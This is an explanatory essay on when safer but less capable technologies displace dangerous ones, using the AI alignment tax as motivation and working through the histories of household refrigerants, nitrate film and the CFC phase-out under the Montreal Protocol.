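# When Safer but Weaker Technologies Displace More Dangerous Ones

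## What it means for a safer technology to displace a more dangerous one

A safer technology displaces a more dangerous one when it takes over uses that the dangerous one had or would have had. The safer technology often has a drawback, such as being slower, more expensive, less powerful or more awkward to use. In some historical cases people accepted the drawback and the dangerous technology almost disappeared. In others they kept using the dangerous technology, either alone or alongside the safer one.

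People who worry about advanced AI have a practical reason to ask what determines whether a safer technology displaces a more dangerous one. Many developers are building AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions over many steps, and part of the worry is that a capable agent could pursue a goal its makers never intended. Some researchers therefore propose kinds of AI that would be less dangerous because they do less. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, for instance, would estimate what is true and would have no incentive to influence the world through its answers. Even if a design like this worked and could do most of what people want from an agent, it would be useful but would not reduce the danger much unless it led fewer people to build agents.

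### Differential technology development

Such proposals follow a general strategy called differential technology development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that make them less dangerous. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom later restated the principle in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), giving priority to slowing technologies that raise existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) and speeding up those that lower it.

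In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea into advice for governments, research funders and companies. They distinguish four groups of technologies. Risk-increasing technologies do insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe. Safety technologies modify a risk-increasing technology so that it does less harm, while defensive technologies lower the risk without changing the technology itself. Substitute technologies achieve similar benefits to a risk-increasing technology with less risk. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, gives the example of a fossil-fuel power plant in a book chapter with the same main title. Carbon capture at the plant is a safety technology, and clean energy is a substitute for the plant.

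A safer technology displaces a more dangerous one by substituting for it, and much depends on what counts as "similar" in that definition. Sandberg mentions proposals to vaccinate wild animals with a live virus that spreads the vaccine from one animal to the next. A vaccine that needs no virus could serve the same purpose at less risk, but it presumably wouldn't spread by itself, so somebody would have to reach every animal, which would cost more. This disadvantage is a *performance penalty*, which is what a user gives up in speed, cost, power or convenience by choosing the safer technology. Displacement needs little explanation when there is no penalty, and is more interesting when the substitute is good enough for some people but not for others.

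According to Sandbrink and colleagues, the strategy depends on being able to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives relative to other technologies. They conclude that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the strategy but reaches the same conclusion.

Sandberg discusses a conjecture of Bostrom's that, unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. This is part of the reason to work on the order in which technologies arrive instead of simply banning dangerous ones. If the conjecture is true, no substitute can permanently keep out a dangerous capability, but which comes first can still matter a great deal. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines or antibiotics had to come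 after long sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have spared the New World its massive pandemics.

He also sees an advantage in speeding up safer technologies. One funder can be enough to get a safer technology invented, whereas a ban can fail because one capable party ignores it. Displacement takes many more people than invention, because the users of the dangerous technology must each give it up, or somebody must decide for them.

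### The alignment tax

In AI, the performance penalty is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. An aligned system is, loosely, one that tries to do what the people it works for want. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry gives a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano as the earliest known use, and reports that Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on a forum about AI risk, includes extra developer time, extra computing power and any loss of performance in the tax. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If alignment destroyed all of a system's performance, people would have to choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. The page's contributors expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between these extremes.

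Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to pay it, which means companies and governments hold a system back until it is aligned. The EA Forum's entry on the subject mentions both persuading individual actors to pay and coordinating a group of them to pay together. The other way is to reduce the tax until developers are willing to pay what remains. According to Christiano, researchers can do this by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing different algorithms that are easier to align from the start. The first approach produces what Sandbrink calls a safety technology. Only the second produces a substitute, and a proposal such as Scientist AI falls into this category.

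The size of the tax is an empirical question, and researchers' expectations have differed considerably. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who trained language models with human feedback, wanted a method without a tax because a tax gives people an incentive to use more capable but unaligned models. Askell and colleagues had written a few months earlier that larger models do not incur significant alignment taxes. Kornai and colleagues (2023) went further and promised a "safety dividend" from their own proposal, under which a more rational system would be both more capable and safer. If they are right, the tax is negative and users should switch without persuasion.

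The tax also has a limited scope. In a comment on *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano 2019), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that Christiano applied the tax to the problem of getting a system to try to do what people want, not to making it competent or coping with AI's wider effects. A society could bear the whole tax and still have trouble with the effects of well-behaved AI.

### Safer for whom, and compared with what

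A safer technology can displace a dangerous one completely, leaving it with practically no uses. It can also displace it in only some uses, while the dangerous technology survives where its advantages are greatest. Or the two may coexist, with the safer technology finding its own users and taking few or none from its rival. File sharing, which the entertainment industry fought in court for years, is a fair example of partial displacement, although the harm in question was lost sales. According to Sandberg, technical innovation in file sharing seems to have slowed because streaming became convenient and fairly cheap, but file sharing remains viable, and people still innovate actively in hidden networks.

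The value of partial displacement depends on how the harm arises. If every use adds a little pollution, halving the uses halves the pollution. But if a single use could cause a disaster, partial displacement may leave most of the danger in place, especially if the remaining users are those who want the dangerous capability for its own sake.

Displacement is the difference between how much a dangerous technology is used and how much it would have been used without the safer one. Sales of the safer technology are a poor measure of this. Suppose a dangerous technology has 100 uses, and after a safer rival arrives, the rival has 50 and the dangerous one has 90. If the dangerous technology would have stayed at 100 without the rival, the rival displaced 10 uses, and its other 40 are new. If it would have grown to 140, the rival displaced 50. If it would have fallen to 90 anyway, the rival displaced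 nothing. The observed numbers are the same in all three cases. Nobody observes what would have happened without the rival, so every historical claim about displacement depends on an argument about it.

Calling a technology "safer" also requires saying for whom or what. *Thinking Out Loud*, an informal forum post on safety technologies, gives the example of sport utility vehicles, which protect their occupants but shift risk onto people in smaller cars. *The Ethical and Responsible Development and Application of Advanced Brain Machine Interfaces* recommends that innovators ask "risk to whom or what?" rather than consider only the risks to their own enterprise.

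A typology from risk analysis sorts the possibilities by whether the new risk is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people:

| | Same people bear it | Other people bear it |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of risk** | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| **Different kind of risk** | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

*The low-carbon risk society* applies these four categories to solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-efficiency retrofits, and lists twelve risk trade-offs for each. All three technologies reduce carbon emissions, but each has trade-offs in all four categories. So a claim that one technology is safer than another is incomplete unless it specifies the hazard and who is exposed to it.

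### A rule of choice

*External harm* is harm that falls on people other than those who choose a technology. It matters for displacement because the people choosing may have little reason to consider the risk to others. Bostrom includes an extreme form of it among the ways a civilisation could be devastated. In his scenario, somebody invents a profitable process whose disastrous side effects fall on the whole world and are hard to regulate.

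A simple rule shows how external harm and the performance penalty interact. Let *h* be the harm to the user that the user avoids by switching to the safer technology, and *t* any charge or sanction for staying with the dangerous one. Let *V* be the performance the user loses and *C* the one-off cost of switching, with everything in the same units. The user switches if

*h* + *t* > *V* + *C*.

External harm appears nowhere in the rule. Take a user with *V* = 6, *C* = 2 and *h* = 3, whose use of the dangerous technology also does external harm of 20. Switching would avoid total harm of 3 + 20 = 23 at a cost of 6 + 2 = 8, so society as a whole gains 15. The user, however, compares a benefit of 3 with a cost of 8 and stays put. Only a charge above 5 changes the decision. (The charge does not enter the social sum, because what the user pays somebody else receives.)

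Users differ in how much they need the performance. The table keeps *C*, *h* and the external harm at their earlier values and varies only the penalty.

| Performance lost (*V*) | User's cost of switching (*V* + *C*) | Gain to society from the switch | User switches if *t* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| 15 | 17 | 6 | 14 |
| 24 | 26 | −3 | 23 |

With a charge of 10, the user who loses 6 switches and the other two stay, so the safer technology displaces the more dangerous one in only some uses. At a charge of 20, which equals the external harm, the user who loses 15 also switches. The user who loses 24 would pay the charge and keep using the more dangerous technology, and society is better off as a result. Complete displacement would require a charge above 23 or a better substitute. If the external harm were 2,000 instead of 20, society would be better off if all three switched,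 but they would have no more reason of their own to do so than before.

Christiano's two approaches fit into the same inequality. Reducing the tax means lowering *V*. With no charge, the user in the first row would switch once the penalty fell from 6 to below 1. Paying the tax means switching even though *V* is still high. The user does this either because a sanction makes staying with the more dangerous technology expensive, or because they care about other people's losses and so count some of the external harm as part of *h*.

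The rule is crude. It assumes that users know *h*, although they act on the harm they believe exists, and that official sanctions are enforced in practice. Sandberg gives the example of the permissive action links of the 1960s, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were mandatory, but officers resented them, installation lagged for years, and someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg also considers general-purpose technologies especially hard to evaluate in advance, because their effects are indirect and mix good with bad. Any figure for the external harm of an AI agent is therefore open to dispute.

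### Five views of what decides

Writers on technology disagree about which part of this calculation usually decides the outcome. One view is that users switch voluntarily when they lose little by it, so the performance penalty decides nearly everything. Another is that binding legal limits matter most, because a good substitute often appears only after a limit gives companies a reason to look for one. Others emphasize an early lead, arguing that past adoption largely determines which technology performs well and costs little. This can end in lock-in, where a technology keeps winning even though a rival would have been better with equal development. Most users may also hardly choose at all, leaving the decision to gatekeepers, the few parties who can make a technology the default for many others or switch it off for them. The most pessimistic view is that a safer technology tends to move danger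 elsewhere or add to it, for instance because people who feel protected take on riskier work.

Each of these views has a historical case that suits it very well, but some caution is needed because well-known examples in this field are sometimes debatable or unrepresentative. Sandberg finds the content, length and effect of two bans often cited as successes highly debatable: imperial China's ban on overseas trade and an Ottoman ban on printing. He also finds little evidence that the Ottoman ban was comprehensive. He thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are poor guides to how far money can speed up a technology, because a superpower in an arms race spent a noticeable fraction of its budget on them.

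Famous displacements are also a selected sample. People write histories of substitutes that drove a dangerous product off the market, but rarely of those that sold a few thousand units and disappeared. There is also little to write about a dangerous technology that nobody developed because something safer already did the job. A famous case can therefore show that a mechanism is possible, and sometimes how it worked in detail, but it is weak evidence of how often the mechanism succeeds.

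## The view that users switch when they lose little: household refrigerants and photographic film

The simplest of the five views is that people voluntarily give up a dangerous technology once a safer one does the job about as well. This is most plausible when the people who choose the technology also bear its hazard. In the rule of choice, the harm that users spare themselves (*h*) then outweighs the lost performance (*V*) and the cost of switching (*C*) without any charge.

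The view also explains why some safer technologies fail. If one doesn't sell, it is probably worse at the job, and the way to help it is to improve it rather than ban its rival. The view would be weakened if a safer technology failed to spread even though users would lose almost nothing by switching, or if one spread without compulsion even though users lost a lot.

Household refrigeration is a useful case because families breathed whatever leaked from the machines in their kitchens. It also allows an unusual comparison between two fairly safe refrigerants. The first existed well before 1930, but almost no American home used it. The second appeared in 1930 and had become dominant by about the Second World War.

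### What a household refrigerant had to do

A compression refrigerator moves heat by boiling and condensing a liquid called the refrigerant. The refrigerant evaporates at low pressure inside the cold compartment and absorbs heat. A compressor squeezes the vapour, which condenses in a coil outside the compartment and releases the heat to air or cooling water. A valve then lets the liquid back into the low-pressure side.

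*Chapter III Refrigerants (Part 1)* (1927), an engineering text reproduced on the website Survivorpedia, lists fourteen properties that a refrigerant should have. These include a low enough boiling point, a modest condensing pressure and a low price. A refrigerant should also not react with metals, burn, or injure anyone who breathes it. No refrigerant then in use had all fourteen properties. More than 75 per cent of the roughly 500,000 household machines in the United States used sulphur dioxide, and more than 90 per cent of the larger commercial plants used ammonia. The pressures and heat figures below come from the same text.

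| Refrigerant | Condensing pressure at 86 °F (pounds per square inch, gauge) | Heat absorbed per pound (Btu) | Main hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 52 | 141 | Toxic; forms an acid with water |
| Methyl chloride | 81 | 140 | Toxic; explosive at some concentrations |
| Ammonia | 155 | 474 | Toxic, flammable and corrosive |
| Carbon dioxide | 1,024 | 57 | Few, apart from the high pressure |

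The Survivorpedia text also ranks six refrigerants for household use. It places sulphur dioxide first for operating pressure and last for the danger of breathing small amounts, and carbon dioxide the reverse. Makers of household machines had settled on sulphur dioxide, the worst of the six to breathe, because they wanted to cool the condenser with air. Air cooling made a machine simpler and cheaper to buy and install, but it had not proved practical above about 150 pounds of pressure. Ammonia was just over that limit and carbon dioxide was far above it.

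Hamilton (1963), in *The Organic Fluorochemicals Industry*, an account by a research manager's department at the chemical company DuPont, calls carbon dioxide nearly ideal apart from its pressure, which made the equipment almost prohibitively bulky and prone to leaks. The US Navy nevertheless allowed no other refrigerant aboard its ships. Merchant shipping had adopted carbon dioxide long before. By 1890 it was the preferred choice for almost all marine installations, according to Pearson (2022), in *Development of refrigeration and heat pump systems*, because most alternatives were highly flammable or highly toxic. A crew at sea cannot easily get away from a leak, so *h* was presumably larger there than in a house, and a ship's owner could justify heavier machinery. The Navy's case is different because its captains were ordered to use carbon dioxide.

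Sulphur dioxide had a smell that warned people of a leak, but methyl chloride had only a faint one. Methyl chloride could also explode when it made up 10 to 15 per cent of the air, although nobody could have stayed in a room with that much of it for more than a minute or two. Doctors knew little about the gas. In *Methyl Chloride Poisoning from Domestic Refrigerators*, published in August 1929, Kegel, McNally and Pope remarked that toxicology textbooks either mentioned it briefly or left out its toxic properties.

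Users respond to the harm they believe exists, and for much of the 1920s the sellers of methyl chloride refrigerators told them there was none. Cincinnati Magazine's *Refrigeration Was A Wonderful Invention When It Wasn't Trying To Kill You* reprints a 1923 advertisement that called the gas harmless, odourless and non-poisonous. After a report that it had killed two people in Danbury, Connecticut, Time magazine told its readers that laboratory work and 25 years of use in the French Navy had shown methyl chloride to be a wholly safe refrigerant. Then in August 1929, a series of deaths in Chicago that people blamed on methyl chloride refrigerators caused a panic among the manufacturers.

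### How General Motors found R-12

General Motors owned Frigidaire, a leading refrigerator maker whose machines used sulphur dioxide. According to Hamilton, a series of fatal leaks in places such as hospitals and theatres had alarmed the public, and in 1928 the company concluded that it could not fix the existing refrigerants. It asked a small group that included Thomas Midgley, Albert Henne and Robert McNary to find a new one. Midgley was a mechanical engineer who had already discovered that tetraethyl lead stops engines from knocking. Charles Kettering, the head of research, recalled in a radio talk, *Twice in a Lifetime*, that the gas must not burn, poison or irritate, and should not be expensive.

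The group looked for patterns in the periodic table. Known refrigerants contained only a handful of elements. According to Invention & Technology's *Freon* (2010), the flammability of these elements' compounds fell from left to right across the table and their toxicity fell from bottom to top, and both trends pointed towards fluorine in the upper right. Fluorine seemed unpromising because chemists knew its compounds mainly as corrosive poisons, but the group correctly suspected that impurities had caused many of the bad reports.

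A mistake in the literature also helped. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Refrigerant Safety*, describes how a published boiling point for carbon tetrafluoride, which was much too high, put that compound in the range the group wanted and drew their attention to organic fluorides. They chose dichlorodifluoromethane, which has one carbon, two chlorine and two fluorine atoms. Engineers later called it R-12, and DuPont sold it as Freon. The group made it by reacting carbon tetrachloride with antimony trifluoride, a method the Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts had reported decades earlier.

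Midgley's group exposed a guinea pig to the gas, and the animal was unharmed. A second sample killed the next animal. The antimony trifluoride used to make that sample contained water, which led to the formation of phosgene, a poison gas. According to the EPA, four of the five available bottles were contaminated this way. Kettering, in his *Biographical Memoir of Thomas Midgley, Jr*, gives the number as three or four batches, of which only the first was harmless, but he also thinks Midgley nearly missed the discovery. If the group had opened a contaminated bottle first, they might have concluded that fluorine compounds were as deadly as expected.

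Midgley's group took roughly three days to identify Freon and make a first sample, but the whole process took longer than the popular story of a three-day invention suggests. Giunta (2006) questions that story in *Thomas Midgley, Jr., and the invention of chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants*, subtitled "It ain't necessarily so". Accounts also disagree about when Midgley received the assignment. The EPA gives 1926 and EBSCO's *Midgley Introduces Dichlorodifluoromethane as a Refrigerant Gas* gives early 1930, but Hamilton gives 1928, as do most of the other histories, including Calm's *The next generation of refrigerants I*. Midgley announced the result to the American Chemical Society in April 1930, inhaling a lungful of the gas and blowing out a candle with it. Commercial quantities followed in early 1931, so the whole process took more than two years.

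In *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*, Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930) reported a study they carried out at the US Bureau of Mines, at Midgley's suggestion and with Frigidaire's cooperation. They noted that the public would be breathing the vapour of an organic fluorine compound for the first time. Frigidaire had a commercial interest in a good result, but it helped test the refrigerant before selling it.

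### How quickly it spread

R-12 boils at about −30 °C. This is between the boiling points that a table by the European engineering federation REHVA gives for methyl chloride (−24 °C) and ammonia (−33 °C), two refrigerants that engineers already knew how to handle. Its working pressure suited air-cooled household machines. Manufacturers had to modify their equipment, but they did not need machinery nearly as heavy as carbon dioxide required. The performance penalty was close to zero, though the gas was an added expense.

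General Motors and DuPont formed a joint company to make R-12, and by Hamilton's account they took immediate steps to supply the entire refrigeration industry. Hamilton worked for DuPont, which may explain the account's favorable tone. If Frigidaire had kept the gas to itself, its competitors would have had to keep using sulphur dioxide, however much their customers wanted something else.

The change still took most of a decade. Home refrigerators of the 1930s used sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride, isobutane and methyl formate as well as R-12, according to ACHR News' *Refrigerator Designs of the 1930s and 40s*. An encyclopedia entry, *Refrigerators and Freezers*, says the change was complete by about the time of the Second World War.

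Few families had to replace an existing refrigerator. The Henry Ford's *General Electric "Monitor-Top" Refrigerator, circa 1934*, a museum page, gives the share of American households with an electric refrigerator as 10 per cent in 1930 and 56 per cent in 1940. Even if every household that had one in 1930 still had one in 1940, more than four-fifths of the 1940 share (46 of 56 percentage points) came from new owners. A first-time buyer has no old machine to scrap, so *C* is zero, and even a modest *h* is enough. R-12 displaced sulphur dioxide mainly through sales to households that had never owned a sulphur dioxide refrigerator. Displacement is harder when the safer technology arrives after everybody has bought the dangerous one.

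It would be a mistake to credit R-12 with all of that growth. More homes had electricity, and refrigerators had become more reliable and affordable. Some of the new owners would have bought a sulphur dioxide machine if there had been nothing else, and those are the displaced uses. Others would have kept their iceboxes. Later sales of R-12 are an even worse guide. By the early 1960s refrigeration accounted for only about 40 per cent of US fluorochemical sales and aerosol sprays for about half, Hamilton reports, and a can of hairspray displaced no toxic refrigerant. (The damage that these gases do to the ozone layer was unknown at the time.)

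Fear also played a part. Hamilton thinks that the public's exposure to the older gases contributed much to the enthusiasm for Freon. The Chicago deaths cannot have prompted General Motors' search, which had already started, but they came less than two years before R-12 went on sale. Nobody can say how fast R-12 would have spread in a calmer market. The case does show fairly well that fear was not enough by itself. American households did not switch to carbon dioxide, even though it was available while people were dying from refrigerant leaks, but they did switch when a safe gas came in a convenient machine.

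### Why large plants kept ammonia

Ammonia remained the most popular refrigerant in large industrial systems, especially for processing and storing food and drink, and according to Calm it still held that position well into the 2000s. Cold stores had access to the same substitute as household kitchens, so their different choices must come from what each had to gain or lose by switching.

A pound of ammonia absorbs more than three times as much heat as a pound of sulphur dioxide, and its advantage over R-12 is larger still. This was a nuisance in small machines, because the valve had to meter a tiny trickle of liquid and a slight fault would upset the flow. In large plants the flow was big enough to control easily, and engineers preferred a refrigerant that absorbed more heat per pound. Ammonia's pressure also mattered less there, because a large plant could use water cooling and sturdy equipment.

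Price had the same effect. Hamilton points out that adding fluorine to a molecule costs money, so a fluorochemical succeeds only where customers value the extra stability enough to pay for it. A family buying a sealed machine hardly noticed the cost of the small amount of gas inside, but an operator filling a warehouse system would. However, Pearson observes that ammonia pipework today usually needs welded steel, which costs more than the brazed copper in fluorocarbon systems.

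The other half of the usual explanation is that trained staff kept the hazard under control, which is plausible. An industrial operator can put the machinery in a separate room and pay someone to deal with leaks, which ammonia's smell makes easy to notice. If so, *h* was smaller in a plant than in a home. But the people breathing the ammonia may have been mostly employees, while the owner who chose it was somewhere else. Part of the harm would then be external, and ammonia's survival would be weaker evidence that users had weighed the danger and found it acceptable. Both accounts may well have been true in different plants.

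### Photographic film in three markets

The choice for photographic film was between two plastics that could carry the light-sensitive layer. Kodak developed film on a base of cellulose nitrate in the late 1880s, which was clear and strong but dangerous. Nuckolls and Matson, two engineers at the product-testing organisation Underwriters' Laboratories, told the film industry in 1936 that nitrate film ignites at a low temperature, burns extremely fast, and can decompose into poisonous and explosive gases. Projection Engineering (1930) warned that if those gases do not burn at once, they can ignite later when they reach fresh air.

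The safer alternative was cellulose acetate, or "safety film". It was available by about 1916, when manufacturers first submitted it to Underwriters' Laboratories, which listed it as slow-burning. Early versions cost more than nitrate, shrank with age and tore more easily. These drawbacks mattered more for some uses than for others.

Home movies were the easiest market for safety film. Kodak launched its 16 mm system for amateurs in 1923 and sold the film only on a safety base. By the usual account, it chose the width partly so that nobody could slit standard 35 mm nitrate film down the middle and run it through a home projector. Families showed their reels only a few times a year, so they could tolerate the weaker base, and a fireproof projection booth was impractical at home. This looks like a smooth voluntary switch, although Kodak chose the material for its customers, at a time when there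 were few amateur cameras to replace.

Many hospitals went on buying nitrate X-ray film after safety film went on sale in the mid-1920s, and they kept years of old nitrate sheets in storage. Switching should have been nearly as easy for them, because an X-ray is taken on a single sheet that isn't run through a projector hundreds of times, so acetate's main weakness hardly mattered.

On 15 May 1929, X-ray film caught fire in a poorly ventilated basement storeroom at the Cleveland Clinic. The room held more than 4,000 envelopes of film, according to Cleveland Clinic Magazine's *Grief Would Be Defeat*. Cleveland Historical's *The Cleveland Clinic X-Ray Fire of 1929* estimates the weight at three to four tons. A steamfitter who had come to repair a leaking pipe found thick smoke and tried to put the fire out, but failed. Explosions followed, and a yellow-brown cloud spread through the building.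 Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Clinic Disaster* counts 123 dead, including 80 patients or visitors and 43 employees.

Investigators from the Ohio Inspection Bureau could not determine what had set the film off. According to another Cleveland Historical page, they offered three theories in a report to the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers. Later accounts blame either the steam pipe or an unguarded 100-watt light bulb. Chemists also disagreed about the gases, as the International Review of Educational Cinematography's *Fire and Film* (1929) noted within months. Case Western names phosgene as the main poison, but phosgene contains chlorine and cellulose nitrate does not. The colour of the cloud fits nitrogen dioxide better.

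The local histories and the clinic's own magazine all place the Cleveland fire in the film store, but several histories of refrigeration blame a refrigerant. *Freon* in Invention & Technology attributes the deaths to an explosion of methyl chloride from a refrigeration system, and EBSCO describes a similar explosion at a Cleveland hospital in the 1920s. The writer Bill Bryson, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, also blames a leaking refrigerator. This is almost certainly a confusion, perhaps with the methyl chloride deaths in Chicago a few months later. The error makes the disaster seem to be the reason for Freon, but General Motors had commissioned its search for a new refrigerant a year earlier.

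The influence of the 1929 Cleveland Clinic fire is easier to see in X-ray film. Case Western reports that the fire led to new safety regulations for American hospitals and stricter enforcement. Cleveland Historical's *94 Dead In Blast* also credits it with national rules on fire safety and labelling. Hospitals switched to acetate film, though it was much the same product in 1930 as in 1928, and Kodak stopped making nitrate X-ray film within about four years.

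Cinemas took the longest to switch from nitrate film. A print might go through projectors hundreds of times, and a film that shrank or tore could stop a show, so the industry kept nitrate and took precautions against fire. In 1929 the International Review of Educational Cinematography relayed a typical list for storage rooms: well-built vaults, extinguishers, self-closing doors, enclosed wiring, metal boxes for the reels and no smoking. It also described a 1925 fire in a New Jersey film laboratory that had fire doors, automatic extinguishers and asbestos-lined walls, but where somebody had left some of the doors open.

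Fire codes and insurers both encouraged and discouraged the switch to acetate. Nuckolls and Matson strongly stressed the importance of following the National Board's regulations for nitrate film. Such rules favoured acetate by making nitrate more expensive to use, but they also made nitrate safe enough to tolerate. Once a cinema had spent the money on a fireproof booth, it could not recover it by changing film. In the terms of Sandbrink and colleagues, the precautions were a safety technology that competed with the substitute. The industry had known about the fire hazard for half a century, but cinemas switched only after Kodak introduced a stronger acetate base, cellulose triacetate, in 1948. Kodak stopped making nitrate cinema film around 1951.

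### A rare disaster against a small saving

The view fits cinema very well but not X-ray film. Hospitals lost little by switching, yet many did so only after a fire in Cleveland killed 123 people. The most likely reason is that such fires were rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety film costs a hospital an extra $500 a year and that a fire would cost it $10 million. A manager who has never heard of such a fire might put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year. The expected loss is then $100 a year, less than the extra cost of safety film, so nitrate looks like the sensible purchase. After reading about Cleveland, the same manager might put the chance at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss rises to $1,000 a year, and the hospital switches.

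The calculation also includes only the hospital's own losses from the fire. Patients and visitors made up about two-thirds of the dead at Cleveland, and they had no say in what the clinic kept in its basement. A hospital that counted their lives in full would have switched at a lower probability of fire. Refrigerator leaks, by contrast, were frequent enough to appear in the newspapers repeatedly, and a family could see that it might be the next victim. The view therefore works best for hazards that users meet often and bear themselves. When the harm is rare or falls on someone else, the explanation must also include a disaster or a regulator.

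The view also assumes that a good substitute exists. R-12 existed because a large company believed that dangerous refrigerants were holding back its sales, and because its chemists happened to open the right bottle. Cinemas waited more than thirty years for an acetate film strong enough to suit them. A manufacturer has much less reason to look for a replacement if its product harms strangers without putting off customers.

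## The view that binding limits create the substitute: the end of CFCs

R-12 turned out to be a product of this kind. It is one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that companies adopted because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. By the 1970s they were in spray cans, insulating foam, air conditioners and the fluids used to clean microchips. CFCs rarely hurt their users directly, but they damaged the ozone layer, which harmed everybody.

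Users gain almost nothing by switching (*h* is close to zero), so they won't buy a substitute that costs more than a CFC, and nobody will pay for the research that might make it cheaper. People who hold the second view of displacement conclude that a binding legal limit should come before a good substitute exists. The limit makes the dangerous product expensive to keep using (a higher *t*), which creates customers for a replacement, and companies then do the research that brings *V* and *C* down.

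Economists call this induced innovation. John Hicks argued in 1932 that when something used in production becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it or do without it. A legal limit works much like a rise in price. *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019), a review by the think tank ITIF, cites research in which stricter regulation increased innovation, which then made compliance cheaper.

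CFCs are a good test of this view because the rival explanation is that the law merely required companies to use substitutes they already had. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023; published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* as Dugoua 2025) was the first quantitative study of which explanation is right.

### How CFCs damage the ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. In the stratosphere, well above the weather, it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and over the years they drift upwards. In 1974 the chemists Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, explained what happens to them there. Almost any molecule falls apart if it absorbs ultraviolet light of a short enough wavelength, as Rowland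 later put it in a Nobel lecture, and a CFC that rises high enough meets such light. For R-12 the reactions are:

CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The freed chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone in the second reaction and loses it in the third. It can then react with another ozone molecule. According to a Columbia University summary, each chlorine atom destroys roughly 10,000 ozone molecules, so a small amount of gas can do a lot of damage. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts and probably lowers yields from farms and fisheries.

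The stability that made R-12 safe in a kitchen was also part of the hazard, because a gas that broke down quickly near the ground would not have reached the ozone layer.

### The aerosol ban of 1978

Spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC use in the mid-1970s. In March 1978 three federal agencies banned CFC propellants in all but essential products. According to the Federal Register (1993), the ban cut CFC use in aerosols by about 95 per cent and eliminated nearly half of the country's total CFC consumption. Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries introduced similar bans.

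The substitutes existed before the ban, so this case supports the view less strongly than it would if the ban had produced them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), one of the three agencies, expected the phase-out to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol cans that Americans bought each year. Most of the others already used different propellants, and pump sprays and roll-on deodorants needed none. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that releases of CFCs from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of about 40 per cent before the ban took effect. Some manufacturers no doubt expected the ban, while others, including DuPont, worried about their public image. The disadvantage of switching was so small that a little concern for strangers was enough to outweigh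 it.

Refrigeration, foam and solvents had no equivalent of the pump spray. According to Dugoua, who draws on Edward Parson's history of the ozone negotiations, several chemical companies began research on substitutes in the late 1970s. In 1980 the EPA proposed to freeze the remaining uses of CFCs, but American industry blocked the proposal, and the following year an administration hostile to regulation took office. The companies ended their research at about the same time. They estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and without a law nobody would buy them.

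This episode supports the view better than the aerosol ban does, because the same companies, with much the same chemical knowledge, started work on substitutes when a limit looked likely and stopped when it didn't.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1985 scientists reported extensive ozone loss over Antarctica, which became known as the ozone hole. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to cut production and imports of certain CFCs to 50 per cent of 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). They also agreed to freeze production of halons, related chemicals used to fight fires.

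Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that the outcome was uncertain until the last minute. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his administration and approved the treaty. Britain, the treaty's main opponent in Europe, had just given up the presidency of the European Community, which left countries that favoured limits to lead the negotiations. If Benedick's account is right, the treaty did not depend on a laboratory having already found a substitute for CFCs.

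The members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs. Without these measures, a country could have refused to sign, taken over the production that members gave up and exported what it made. The measures meant that a country would lose customers if it stayed out. The rules also reassured each chemical company that its foreign competitors would face the same limit.

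Amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 turned the 50 per cent cut into a complete phase-out and added more chemicals. Within a decade of the original treaty, world production and consumption of CFCs had fallen by more than 80 per cent. Some of this reduction required no new chemistry. Companies found they could recycle CFCs or waste less, and in 1988 American regulators approved an existing gas, HCFC-22, for making fast-food packaging. But air conditioners and refrigerators could not stop using CFCs entirely until someone developed new refrigerants.

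### Counting patents and papers

Dugoua measured the amount of work on those replacements before and after 1987. She listed 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts had identified as the best candidates. Twelve came from a December 1988 report on how possible substitutes would behave in the atmosphere, and two came from later histories. She then searched American patents and a large collection of scientific articles for every name of each molecule (HCFC-22 has 39 other names) and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. She dated each patent by its application, which is closer to the invention than the grant date is.

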